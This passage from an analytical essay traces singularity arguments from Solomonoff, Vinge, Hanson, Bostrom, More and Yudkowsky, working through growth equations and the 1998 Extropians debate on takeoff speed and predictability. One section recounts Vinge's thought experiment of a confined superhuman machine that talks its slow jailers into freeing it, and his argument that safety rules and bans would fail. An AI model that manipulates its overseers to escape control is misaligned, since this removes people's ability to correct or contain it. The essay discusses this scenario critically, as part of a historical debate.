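| G | Machines with many times that capacity | Within the 11 years calculated below |

He avoided the weakness in Good's definition by separating E from F. A single machine as capable as one scientist changes little, but its owner can copy what it has learned into the next machine at almost no cost.

The calculation follows two quantities. One is *c*, the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, which starts at 1. The other is *x*, the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. If R is the yearly spending on machine researchers, the community grows by

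dc/dt = R × x.

Solomonoff assumed that more researchers make computers cheaper at a faster rate:

d(ln x)/dt = A × c.

In his time the price of computing halved about every four years, so he set A to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. If the community doubles in size, the price halves every two years instead. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = R + A × (c² − 1)/2.

Because of the c² term, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any spending above zero.

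To choose a value for R, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would match the world's computer scientists and would cost $100 billion. After forty years of halving every four years, the price would be about $100 million. Someone who then spent $10 million a year would add a tenth of a community in the first year, so R is 0.1. The equation gives these results:

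| Years after the start | Size of the community | Time for the price of computing to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.1 years |
| 8 | 3.8 | 1 year |
| 10 | 11.6 | 4 months |
| 10.9 | 118 | 12 days |
| 11.0 | no value | no value |

(Solomonoff printed 11.11 years, but his equation gives 11.0.) Without the feedback, if the price halved every four years regardless of the number of researchers, the community would be only 4.3 times its original size after 11 years. Spending affects the timing surprisingly little. With ten times as much, the equation reaches infinity after 4.5 years, and with a tenth as much, after 21.4.

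He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. That forecast is less cautious than it sounds, because in his equation the community reaches that size only six weeks before the infinity point, when the price of computing is halving every two weeks. Factories would have to replace their products at that pace. Growth of three or four times depends on much less extreme conditions.

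In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that he might have underestimated the cost of a brain by a factor of 3 to 10 and overestimated the size of machine needed by at least as much. Human scientists share ideas slowly, through speech, but the parts of one large machine could share all their information, so a machine ten times as large might do far more than ten times the work.

A community a hundred times larger might produce a century of inventions in one year. Solomonoff compared this to people encountering relativity, cars, aeroplanes and nuclear bombs all at once. He hoped that the machines would explain each new technology, and that people would refuse to use any they could not understand. He also expected the machines to predict the results of social policies better than anyone had before, although publishing a prediction can make it false by changing what people do.

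### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that a long period of accelerating growth would follow and end with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He quotes Good's definition and his passage on the explosion but stops before the sentence about docility, since his objection is to the growth. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in an earlier working paper with the same title (Thorstad, 2022) but "undersupported" in the published version, which is a weaker charge.

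His objections include that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, leaving those that are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Machines may be better at research, but they will still face this problem.

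Solomonoff's second equation leaves this out, because in it every halving of price takes the same effort, the work of one 1985-sized community for four years. But Thorstad cites a study which found that keeping up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold rise in research effort. Over about 21 doublings, that means each took roughly 14% more effort than the last.

Adding that 14% to Solomonoff's equations moves the infinity point from 11 years to about 14 and a half. In his model, the explosion disappears only if each halving takes at least twice the effort of the one before. As in Roodman's model, ideas can get steadily harder to find without preventing an explosion. Thorstad correctly argues that even a small decline in research productivity builds up over many rounds of improvement, but the calculation already includes this effect. His objection succeeds only if the decline becomes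 much steeper than it was for chips between 1971 and 2014.

It might, since he also argues that growth has physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and forcing more energy through a circuit can overheat it. This is a better objection to Solomonoff, whose argument reaches infinity only if hardware keeps getting cheaper forever.

Slow jobs such as building power stations could hold back machines that design machines, just as they could hold back an automated economy. Thorstad points out that speeding up nine-tenths of a process makes the whole at most ten times faster. But a tenfold gain would still let researchers do ten years of work in one, so a bottleneck of this size would rule out infinitely fast progress but allow a very large speedup.

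### Whether better computers mean more intelligence

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance.

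This depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to find a measure that shows exponential growth, and there is now at least one. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But nobody knows whether a machine that can do tasks twice as long is twice as good at designing machines, as the argument requires.

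The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a rise in intelligence brings at least a proportional rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Turing, who he said was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things. Both replies are sound, and they apply equally to Good's baby Newton.

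### The case for strong returns

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) had already identified the return on reinvested intelligence as the central question. His evidence, like Good's, came from evolution. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and natural selection produced the difference in a few million years. This last stretch of brain evolution was short and had enormous effects, whereas it would have taken longer than everything before it if each improvement had been far harder than the last.

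This is better evidence than a story about one genius, because it covers a long series of improvements. But natural selection designed those brains, and it did not become a better designer as they grew, so the evidence suggests that better brains were attainable but gives no example of a brain that redesigned itself. Yudkowsky also discussed a selection effect like the one that weakens Turchin's series, since only a species whose brain did improve can ask how hard the improvement was.

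Software provides more direct evidence. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Progress would speed up if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency. Estimates fall on both sides of this threshold, but Eth and Davidson thought the true figure was probably above it. Thorstad's point about the size of atoms doesn't apply to software, but his point about bottlenecks does, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and a fixed supply can run only so many experiments.

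The evidence therefore doesn't justify Good's "unquestionably". It better supports a limited explosion, in which machines improve each other quickly for a while and then meet an obstacle, than one that continues through many orders of magnitude. Thorstad himself allows that falling research productivity may not greatly threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. That might be enough for what Turing expected in 1951, since his machines only had to become more capable than the people in charge of them, not approach an infinity point.

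## Whether anyone can foresee what follows

Good expected an intelligence explosion, but he didn't expect it to end forecasting. He guessed what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth, and imagined an American machine and a Russian one agreeing to join together. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, thought such guesses were hopeless because people couldn't tell what would happen once something more intelligent than them existed.

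### A problem for novelists

Vinge first published the idea in a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*. He calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and Danaylov (2012) treats it as the first use of the word in its present sense in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*. Ulam had written of an "essential singularity" 25 years earlier, when recalling a conversation with von Neumann, but Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress rather than the creation of superhuman minds.

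In the column, Vinge compared the arrival of greater intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Physicists can calculate how matter falls towards a black hole, but their equations break down at the centre. He added that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible.

By 1993 Vernor Vinge was describing "an opaque wall across the future" that science fiction writers faced when they tried to work out the consequences of technology. They had once been able to place godlike beings millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now put such beings in the near future. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to lie beyond what they could foresee.

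This is weak evidence about forecasting, because a novelist has a harder job than a forecaster. A forecaster may only want to know whether there will still be people, while a novelist must invent what particular characters think and say, and nobody can write convincing dialogue for a mind far cleverer than their own.

### Four routes and an analogy

Vinge made his full case in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

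- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users, as a single superhuman being.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

He was confident partly because there were several routes, but the first three all depend on better computer hardware, so a single obstacle could block all three. He expected one of the routes to succeed within thirty years because hardware had improved so steadily.

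Vinge expected progress to become much faster once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it, basing this on the history of life. Natural selection tests each new design by letting the animal live or die. Humans can test a plan in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Before digging a pit trap, a hunter can imagine it, realize that the deer would see it, and plan to cover it with branches. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would therefore, he argued, put people in a world as different from the human past "as we humans are from the lower animals".

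Vinge added a loss of foresight to this argument about a change of rate and a change of driver, calling the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In the magazine version published that winter, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote "our old models" instead. An editor may have added "old", but it makes the claim much weaker, since people who discard an old model can often replace it. He was less cautious two years later in *Wired* magazine, where *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995) quoted him as saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

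The rise of humankind is a single case. The analogy gives a reason to expect many surprises, but it doesn't show that nothing can be foreseen. An imaginary biologist watching the first humans could not have predicted cathedrals or taxes, but could have predicted that humans would need food and water, defend their children, and drive out many of the large animals they met.

### Fast minds and strange minds

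Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway process but had not addressed its most disturbing consequence. Good's machine would not be humanity's tool, he wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Drexler, the writer on molecular machines, had proposed confining such a machine and examining its results before anyone used them. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves as the prisoner, with jailers who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the jailers, and Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of its own time the prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that happened to free it.

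Vinge argued that building rules into a machine would not work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would build one without them. He thought competition would also defeat legal bans, because if one country gave up an advance in automation, someone else would get it first. Wiener had worried about a similar pressure to drop human checks.

The prisoner in this example is only *weakly* superhuman, Vinge's term for a mind like a human one that runs faster. A *strongly* superhuman mind would differ in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Strongly superhuman minds might communicate far faster than speech allows, and copy or merge parts of themselves to suit the problem. Vinge thought that ideas of good and evil might not fit such a world, because those ideas assume separate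 minds that stay the same.

His claim about foresight depends heavily on this second kind of mind. A very fast human would be hard to keep up with but would still have recognisable motives. If minds can merge and divide, a forecaster might not even know what to count as one person.

### Enhancing people instead

Vinge preferred to reach superhuman intelligence by improving people if possible, an approach he called intelligence amplification. He thought it was probably easier than building a mind from scratch, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and better tools for groups to think together. He also suggested direct links to the brain, and said even a slow link of 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose words from a menu.

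Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was a clearly safer route, but admitted that he couldn't. An informal reviewer had pointed out that enhanced individuals could form a "rather sinister elite". Humans also have instincts for deadly competition that evolved over millions of years, which a mind designed from scratch might lack. In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) still favoured amplification because it might let researchers keep up with events. To reduce the danger, he recommended public research and benefits for as many people as possible.

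Amplification may be only a passing stage, judging by chess. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, played a match in 1998 in which both players used computers, and for some years teams of a human and a computer could beat the best programs. The programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

If amplification did work, it would also affect how much people could foresee. Michael Lorrey, a subscriber to the Extropians' email list, argued in 1998 that the Singularity is like a horizon. As people become more intelligent, they see further ahead, so they never reach the point at which the future becomes incomprehensible. In one of the list messages collected from Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge agreed that people who became superhuman might see it that way. But he compared the change to an embryo growing into a child, and doubted that "horizon" was the right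 word for something so great. He was also unsure whether the resulting beings would still be the same people. In any case, greater foresight later would not help people who have to decide now which machines to build.

### Hanson's invitation

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In 1998 he invited 34 people, including Good, Minsky, Moravec and the physicist Freeman Dyson, to comment on Vinge's version of it (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Those four did not contribute, but thirteen people did, including Hanson, More, Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the science fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin. Vinge answered each of them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians' mailing list. Hanson's website has 15 selected messages from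 the open discussion by Finney and others.

Vinge was used to people doubting that a machine could ever match a human mind. He noticed that this group mostly accepted that one could, but attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

### One word, several claims

Bostrom began by pointing out that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things. *Verticality* means that technology advances extremely fast, *superintelligence* means that someone creates minds far beyond human ability, and *unpredictability* means that nobody can know what follows. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether they were all part of the definition. If a superintelligence arrived and people predicted its effects correctly, it was therefore unclear whether there had been no singularity or Vinge had been wrong about what a singularity is like.

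The Australian writer Damien Broderick passed on a similar list by Sandberg, whose own contribution was about how technology spreads.

| Meaning | Distinguished by | Kind of break with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Verticality: technology advances extremely fast | Bostrom | Change of rate |
| Superintelligence: minds far more capable than people exist | Bostrom | Change of driver |
| Unpredictability: nobody can know what follows | Bostrom | Loss of foresight |
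| Transcension: people become something completely different | Sandberg | Change of driver and loss of foresight |
| Inflexion point: progress reaches its top speed and begins to slow | Sandberg | Change of rate |
| Wall, or prediction horizon: events become too strange to predict | Sandberg | Loss of foresight |

People used the word "Singularity" for both the inflexion point and verticality, although the two are nearly opposites. Sandberg thought transcension was the most dangerous meaning of the word, because it was so overwhelming that people stopped thinking. They would say that nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity and end the discussion there, as a religious believer might by saying, "It is the Will of God".

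Vinge replied that the wall was part of what he had wanted to convey. He meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails "and some more complicated description is necessary", not that anything became infinite. The claim is modest because it implies that a better description exists, although people may not find it in time.

### Why total ignorance would make steering pointless

Bostrom then objected that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. A government choosing between funding a careful laboratory and a careless one should fund the careful one if it thinks that laboratory has a 60% chance of a good result and the other has a 40% chance. If the result were totally unpredictable, the government would have no grounds for giving them different chances, and so no reason to prefer either.

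Vinge's position was inconsistent. In 1993, he compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which a small push can start, and wrote that people "have the freedom to establish initial conditions", though he admitted that the right push might be hard to identify. If the results were completely unknowable, looking for that push would be pointless, as would preferring to amplify human intelligence over any other route. This inconsistency does not prove that the future is predictable, since a discouraging claim may still be true.

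Bostrom thought that if several superintelligent agents competed, people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour, and that the designers' values would be a further guide. He was also fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread into space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

The last prediction contradicted something Vinge had told Kelly. Vinge had suggested that the Singularity might explain why nobody has found intelligent life elsewhere, because advanced civilisations become too weird for anyone to interact with. In his reply to Brin, he conceded that self-destruction would explain the silence better. The silence is also a problem for Bostrom, because if superintelligences arise at all often and spread as he expected, one should probably have reached the earth by now.

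### Goldfish, insects and explanations

Vinge liked to say that superhumans would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson objected that this ranks all creatures on a single scale, on which each can understand only those near or below it. A goldfish can't understand people because it can't understand anything abstract, not because they are too far above it. Humans have a general language that lets them describe things they have never met, including minds unlike their own. Hanson pointed out how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. He also noted that a group can understand what no single member does.

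Another commenter, Damien Sullivan, based a similar argument on the theory of computation. Given enough time and memory, a simple computer can carry out any calculation that a more powerful one can. If people can follow rules step by step, the same is true of them. Sullivan therefore compared the gap between people and superhumans to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. He granted that some ideas might have too many parts to fit in human memory.

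That exception is larger than it looks. A machine that takes a billion simple steps a second takes 3.6 trillion in an hour, and a person checking one step every second without sleeping would need about 114,000 years to follow them. People can usually avoid checking every step by finding a shorter explanation, but there may not be one.

Hanson's argument also concerns understanding more than prediction. A student may easily follow a proof when a teacher explains it, even if the student could never have predicted its steps. If a superhuman mind invented a new technology, people might be able to understand it afterwards, provided the inventor was willing to explain it. Wiener had already warned that understanding can come too late to be useful.

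Vinge admitted he had no decisive answer to Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found Hanson's view more and more plausible. He now thought the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person. It would make decisions using advice from a huge number of unconscious parts, and would look to others like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

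The programmer Hal Finney was not one of the thirteen, but his message to the list was one of the best replies to the goldfish comparison. He asked what it would mean for an insect to understand people. Insects may understand nothing, but their instincts amount to a simple model of the world, with rules such as flying towards flowers and away from large animals. A butterfly that avoids a person has in effect predicted that the person might be dangerous. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do even better, surviving off people who want to get rid of them. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about superhumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

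However, insects had a great advantage because natural selection had fitted their instincts to large animals over millions of years. Insects with the wrong instincts died, so Finney could observe only the survivors. These instincts often fail when people do something new. Electric lamps, for example, trap moths whose way of steering by light had worked well until then. People who met a superhuman mind for the first time would be in a similar position, though they could at least think about the encounter beforehand.

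### Limits that apply to any mind

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and pointed out that a prediction needn't be certain to be useful. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. The future is completely unpredictable only if people have no reason to think any outcome more likely than another.

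One way to do better than that is to rule things out. Relativity gives strong reasons to think that no signal can travel faster than light, whoever sends it. In 1982, two groups of researchers used physics known since the 1920s to show that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems take impractically long to solve. Nielsen's example was working out the output of a gigantic circuit from a much shorter description of it. As the description gets longer, the time needed can grow exponentially, so even a far better computer would soon be too slow.

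These are real predictions about any future intelligence, and Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals it could not reach. But they are little help with what most people want to know, since a machine that can't send signals faster than light could still govern well, govern badly or ignore humanity. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast when humans run them.

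He also questioned whether very intelligent machines would take over everything people care about. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria can both claim to dominate the earth because they mostly need different things. If machines left some areas of life to people, the human past might remain a good guide there.

### What Vinge gave up

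In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He added that most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of progress might produce a world they couldn't imagine, but that Vinge thought superhuman machines might produce one within a few years.

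On 16 September, Hanson forwarded a message to the list in which Vinge repeated his two statements and added that they did not specify what the later world would be like. Vinge wrote that he enjoyed speculating about that world, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so". Hanson's reply, preserved by Finney and colleagues, began "O.K. Uncle". He wrote that he had assumed Vinge had a specific concept for people to analyse, but that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come, but would not elaborate on or defend them.

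Four days later, Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen, announced that he had discovered what would really happen at the Singularity by listing the possibilities and tossing a coin.

Hanson was right that the weaker claim is vague. Vinge didn't explain how to measure whether an advance is understandable, or whether he meant before or after it happened. But Hanson was too harsh in suggesting that nothing else remained of Vinge's case. Vinge had argued, though only by analogy, that faster simulation would lead to rapid change. He had also described signs that would show whether the Singularity was coming.

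The best of these signs concerned software. Vinge imagined a law of diminishing returns, under which each tenfold improvement in hardware adds only the same fixed amount to what software can do. Large software projects would then keep failing and progress would stall, which is close to Thorstad's later doubts about computing power. The Singularity would be more likely if engineers stopped specifying every detail and turned to less predictable methods modelled on living things. In that case, he thought, biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems within ten or fifteen years. Fourteen years later, in 2012, an artificial neural network won a leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, and such networks now dominate the field. This was a good forecast of the approach to superhuman intelligence, but it didn't describe the world afterward.

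### How much foresight remains

Vinge kept to the weaker claim, saying in 2005 that what lies beyond the Singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which allows for some knowledge. The objections of 1998 do not refute this claim. They show that people can rule out some futures and judge others more likely, but none shows that people could foresee the details.

Predicting an outcome often doesn't require predicting the details. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, or the beginner would be as good a player. But the beginner can confidently predict who will win, knowing the grandmaster's aim and the difference in skill. The same reasoning might work for a superhuman mind if people knew what it was trying to achieve. If they didn't, they could predict only that it would probably succeed at something.

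The speed of change alone could also make the future unpredictable, even without incomprehensible minds. Vinge expected developments that people had thought were a million years away to happen in the next century. If a thousand years' worth of change took place in one year, predicting the following year would be about as hard as predicting the next thousand years is now. Human minds that simply ran faster might be enough to cause this. If the same changes took a century or two, forecasters could keep correcting their models, as they always have. Max More accepted that superintelligence was possible but expected its effects to arrive in a gradual surge. If he was right, people would lose much less foresight than Vinge feared.

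## Sudden or gradual change

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change than More's surge. In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, he imagined computers as capable as human researchers taking over the job of making computers faster. They first double their speed in two years. The second doubling requires the same amount of thinking, but the computers now think twice as fast, so it takes only one year. The third takes six months, the fourth takes three, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the computers' speed becomes infinite.

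Solomonoff had reached a similar result by assuming a growing number of machines, whereas Yudkowsky assumed only that the machines get faster. Yudkowsky called his projection pessimistic because it left out any improvement in the quality of the machines' thinking.

### Hanson's objections from the history of computing

Hanson quoted the calculation on the Extropians' list on 18 September 1998, near the end of the discussion of Vinge's ideas. In the messages by Finney and colleagues, he called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, and then argued against it.

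Hanson wasn't sure whose thinking was supposed to determine how fast computer hardware improved. If it was everyone's, hardware should have improved faster as the population grew, but humanity had tripled since 1930 and the hardware doubling time had not shortened to match. If it was only the thinking of people who design computers, then hiring twice as many next year should halve the doubling time, which Hanson doubted anyone expected. He also doubted that a large group of computer designers could have achieved much in 1700.

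These objections concern the number of researchers, whereas Yudkowsky's calculation concerns their speed. Doubling a team rarely halves the time a project takes, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. If every engineer and everything they used ran twice as fast, they would finish in half the time. This has never happened, so history can't refute the calculation. But the condition is very hard to meet, since builders don't finish a chip factory sooner just because its designers think faster.

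Damien Sullivan pointed out that computers were already helping to design computers. Engineers used one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted they could manage without computers. This loop had produced steady exponential growth, and he saw no reason for the next step to be explosive.

Yudkowsky addressed this point ten years later in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from his debate with Hanson. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers much faster or slower computers would change the eighteen-month doubling time by only about a month, because computing power was not their bottleneck. If that is right, the loop was weak because humans still did the slowest part of the work, and it could become much stronger if machines did that part too.

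In 1998 he conceded more, replying on the same day that he had meant the calculation as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He agreed that it did not describe a plausible situation, since nothing guaranteed that the doublings would continue forever or that the machines would have exactly human abilities. He still maintained that once technology can improve the minds that create it, past human progress no longer shows how fast future progress will be.

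Yudkowsky also wrote that positive feedback "vastly speeds things up", which is not always true. Money in a savings account at 1% earns interest on its interest, so it grows by positive feedback, but it takes 70 years to double. The speed depends on how strong the feedback is, and Yudkowsky's estimate of its strength rested largely on confidence in himself. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project, he could create a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

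### How much harder the doublings must get

Neither man worked out how quickly the doublings would have to get harder to prevent the explosion, but the calculation is short. Suppose each doubling of speed takes *r* times as much work as the one before. The first takes two years. The second takes 2*r* years of work, which researchers at double speed finish in *r* years. Each wait is therefore *r*/2 times as long as the last. If *r* is less than 2, the waits shrink, and all of them together last

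4 / (2 − r) years.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last (*r*) | First three waits, in years | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 years |
| 1.14 | 2, 1.14, 0.65 | 4.7 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.8 | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | No finite time |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.1 | No finite time |

Yudkowsky's case is *r* = 1. Thorstad's figures for chips imply a 14% rise in effort, which delays infinity by only eight months. At *r* = 2, the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel out, and growth is exponential. Above 2, progress slows. Solomonoff's model has the same threshold.

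### Whether intelligence would jump

Hanson had made a more general objection in his main comment on Vinge. He imagined an engineer that keeps redesigning itself to be 1% smarter and works faster after each improvement. If the first improvement takes a week and later ones are no harder, infinitely many improvements take only 101 weeks. But if each improvement is more than 1% harder than the last, each takes longer than the one before, and there is no intelligence explosion.

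He expected the task to get harder because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so extra schooling eventually becomes less useful. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job, then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose through the twentieth century as people found better ways to think and teach, but the rise did not accelerate. Better tools made engineers "smarter" without accelerating Moore's law, because their design tasks became harder too.

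These examples all involve gains in ability, so they are directly relevant to whether machines could improve themselves quickly. Schooling and factory work are less convincing because students and workers cannot rebuild their own brains. Chip design is a better comparison, but its difficulty has risen too slowly to rule out an intelligence explosion.

In his comment, Max More was sure that people would eventually create human-level AI but doubted that superintelligence would follow "quickly and almost automatically". Engineers could easily make a human-level machine run faster, but Vinge himself had said that speeding up a dog's mind would not give it human insights. Sasha Chislenko made a similar point about hardware. If programmers can simulate the intelligence of a small insect today, computers a million times faster will give them "a lot of very fast insects".

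More added that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not worked out how to build anything smarter. A machine might think faster than any one scientist, but a community of scientists can keep pace by dividing up the work. He thought that without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, the next big step might take years, decades or even centuries.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. He replied that a machine with every human ability would far exceed human level, because it would also have a computer's abilities. He imagined Kasparov combined with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that had beaten him. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, pause for a fraction of a second, and have the results of a million moves. A machine might also have a special sense for computer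 code, much as people have a visual system for shapes. It would then write better programs than the people who built it, and could apply that skill to its own code.

Yudkowsky expected uneven progress up to that point. A self-improving program gets stuck if each improvement adds too little intelligence for it to find the next one. He thought this would happen while the program could speed up its existing parts but did not understand its own design well enough to invent new ones. EURISKO, an earlier program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could revise its own rules but could not program new fields for itself. Yudkowsky expected that once a program got past this obstacle, "a sharp snap upwards" would carry it past the human level.

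A sudden change does not require a sudden improvement in hardware. Suppose the first AI design is so inefficient that it needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain to run. If the program then learns to do the same thinking with 1% of that power, it can use the other 99% to think more and find further savings. Years of apparent stagnation could therefore end in a jump, even if computers had been improving steadily.

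Yudkowsky also offered another argument for More's view before answering it. He noted that people all have roughly similar intelligence, perhaps because some general obstacle stops minds at that level, and that it might stop machines there too. He thought this unlikely, because genes largely determine the brain's design and people can't rewrite it, so the human limit is weak evidence about a mind that can rewrite its own design. Still, he wrote several times that More could be right. He thought a machine with an unlucky combination of efficiency and computing power might stay at the human level for years, though he guessed no more than ten.

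This is a good answer to More's comparison with human scientists, who can't copy themselves or edit their own brains. But it works best if machines acquire all the human abilities at about the same time, and so far they haven't. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, more than twenty years before any program could write useful software on request. If machines overtake people in one skill after another, they don't reach the human level at any single moment. A jump could still come late, if one missing skill had been holding back the rest.

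### Whether the world could keep up

More also disputed that everything would change within hours, days or weeks of the first superintelligence, writing, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." Even a very clever machine would have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would need money and have to work with people, companies and other machines at their pace. A handful of such machines would make little difference to the world economy, and millions would still have to fit into existing organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to change how they worked.

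Most of these obstacles limit only a superintelligence's effects on the world. A machine that rewrites its own software does not have to find customers or persuade a sales department to change its habits, so it might become far more intelligent while the economy hardly changes. The need for experiments could hold back both the machine's intelligence and its effects, because researchers need them to improve machines as well as to develop medicines or aircraft. Delays in making new chips could do the same.

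The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that a "simple resistive term", the mathematical equivalent of friction, can make any singularity non-singular. A small change to Yudkowsky's calculation shows how this works. If each doubling also requires three months of building, however fast the researchers think, the waits become two years and three months, then one year and three months, then nine months. They keep shrinking towards three months but never fall below it, so the computers' speed never becomes infinite.

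Even so, ten doublings take only six and a half years, instead of twenty years at the original pace, and make the computers about a thousand times faster. This is a surge in More's sense, but few people would call it gradual. If each round of building took two years, the doublings would never come faster than one every two years. The length of the delays determines whether friction makes the change gentle or only keeps it finite.

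Hanson and Finney had a similar disagreement about the economy. Hanson observed that growth had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had since become enormously faster without much effect on growth. Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's thinking power to matter, but that in a few decades they would be the largest part, and problem-solving might then improve as fast as computers did. Hanson answered that this would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, which might not be fast enough for what Vinge had in mind. But an economy that doubled every two years would grow 32-fold in a decade, far faster than anything in history.

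Finney also suggested that laboratories would produce ideas faster than society could use them, with some people pushing ahead while others hung back. Hanson thought this had long been normal, since people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice.

Anders Sandberg asked how the gap between technological leaders and everyone else would change. A group with better technology can develop the next technology sooner, so its lead may grow. But technology also spreads through trade, publications and copying. For example, Swedes in the 1980s called the mobile phone a "yuppie's teddy bear" because almost all its owners were rich. By the late 1990s, a large share of Swedes had one, and it was no longer a status symbol.

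How far the leaders pull ahead depends on how quickly technology spreads compared with how quickly it improves. If the leaders double their abilities every year and everyone else copies them three years later, the leaders stay eight times ahead. If they double every month and copying still takes three years, they stay 36 doublings ahead, a factor of about 69 billion. Sandberg saw signs that new technologies were spreading faster than before, which would keep the gap smaller. He did not think anyone could say in advance whether greater intelligence would speed up invention more than copying.

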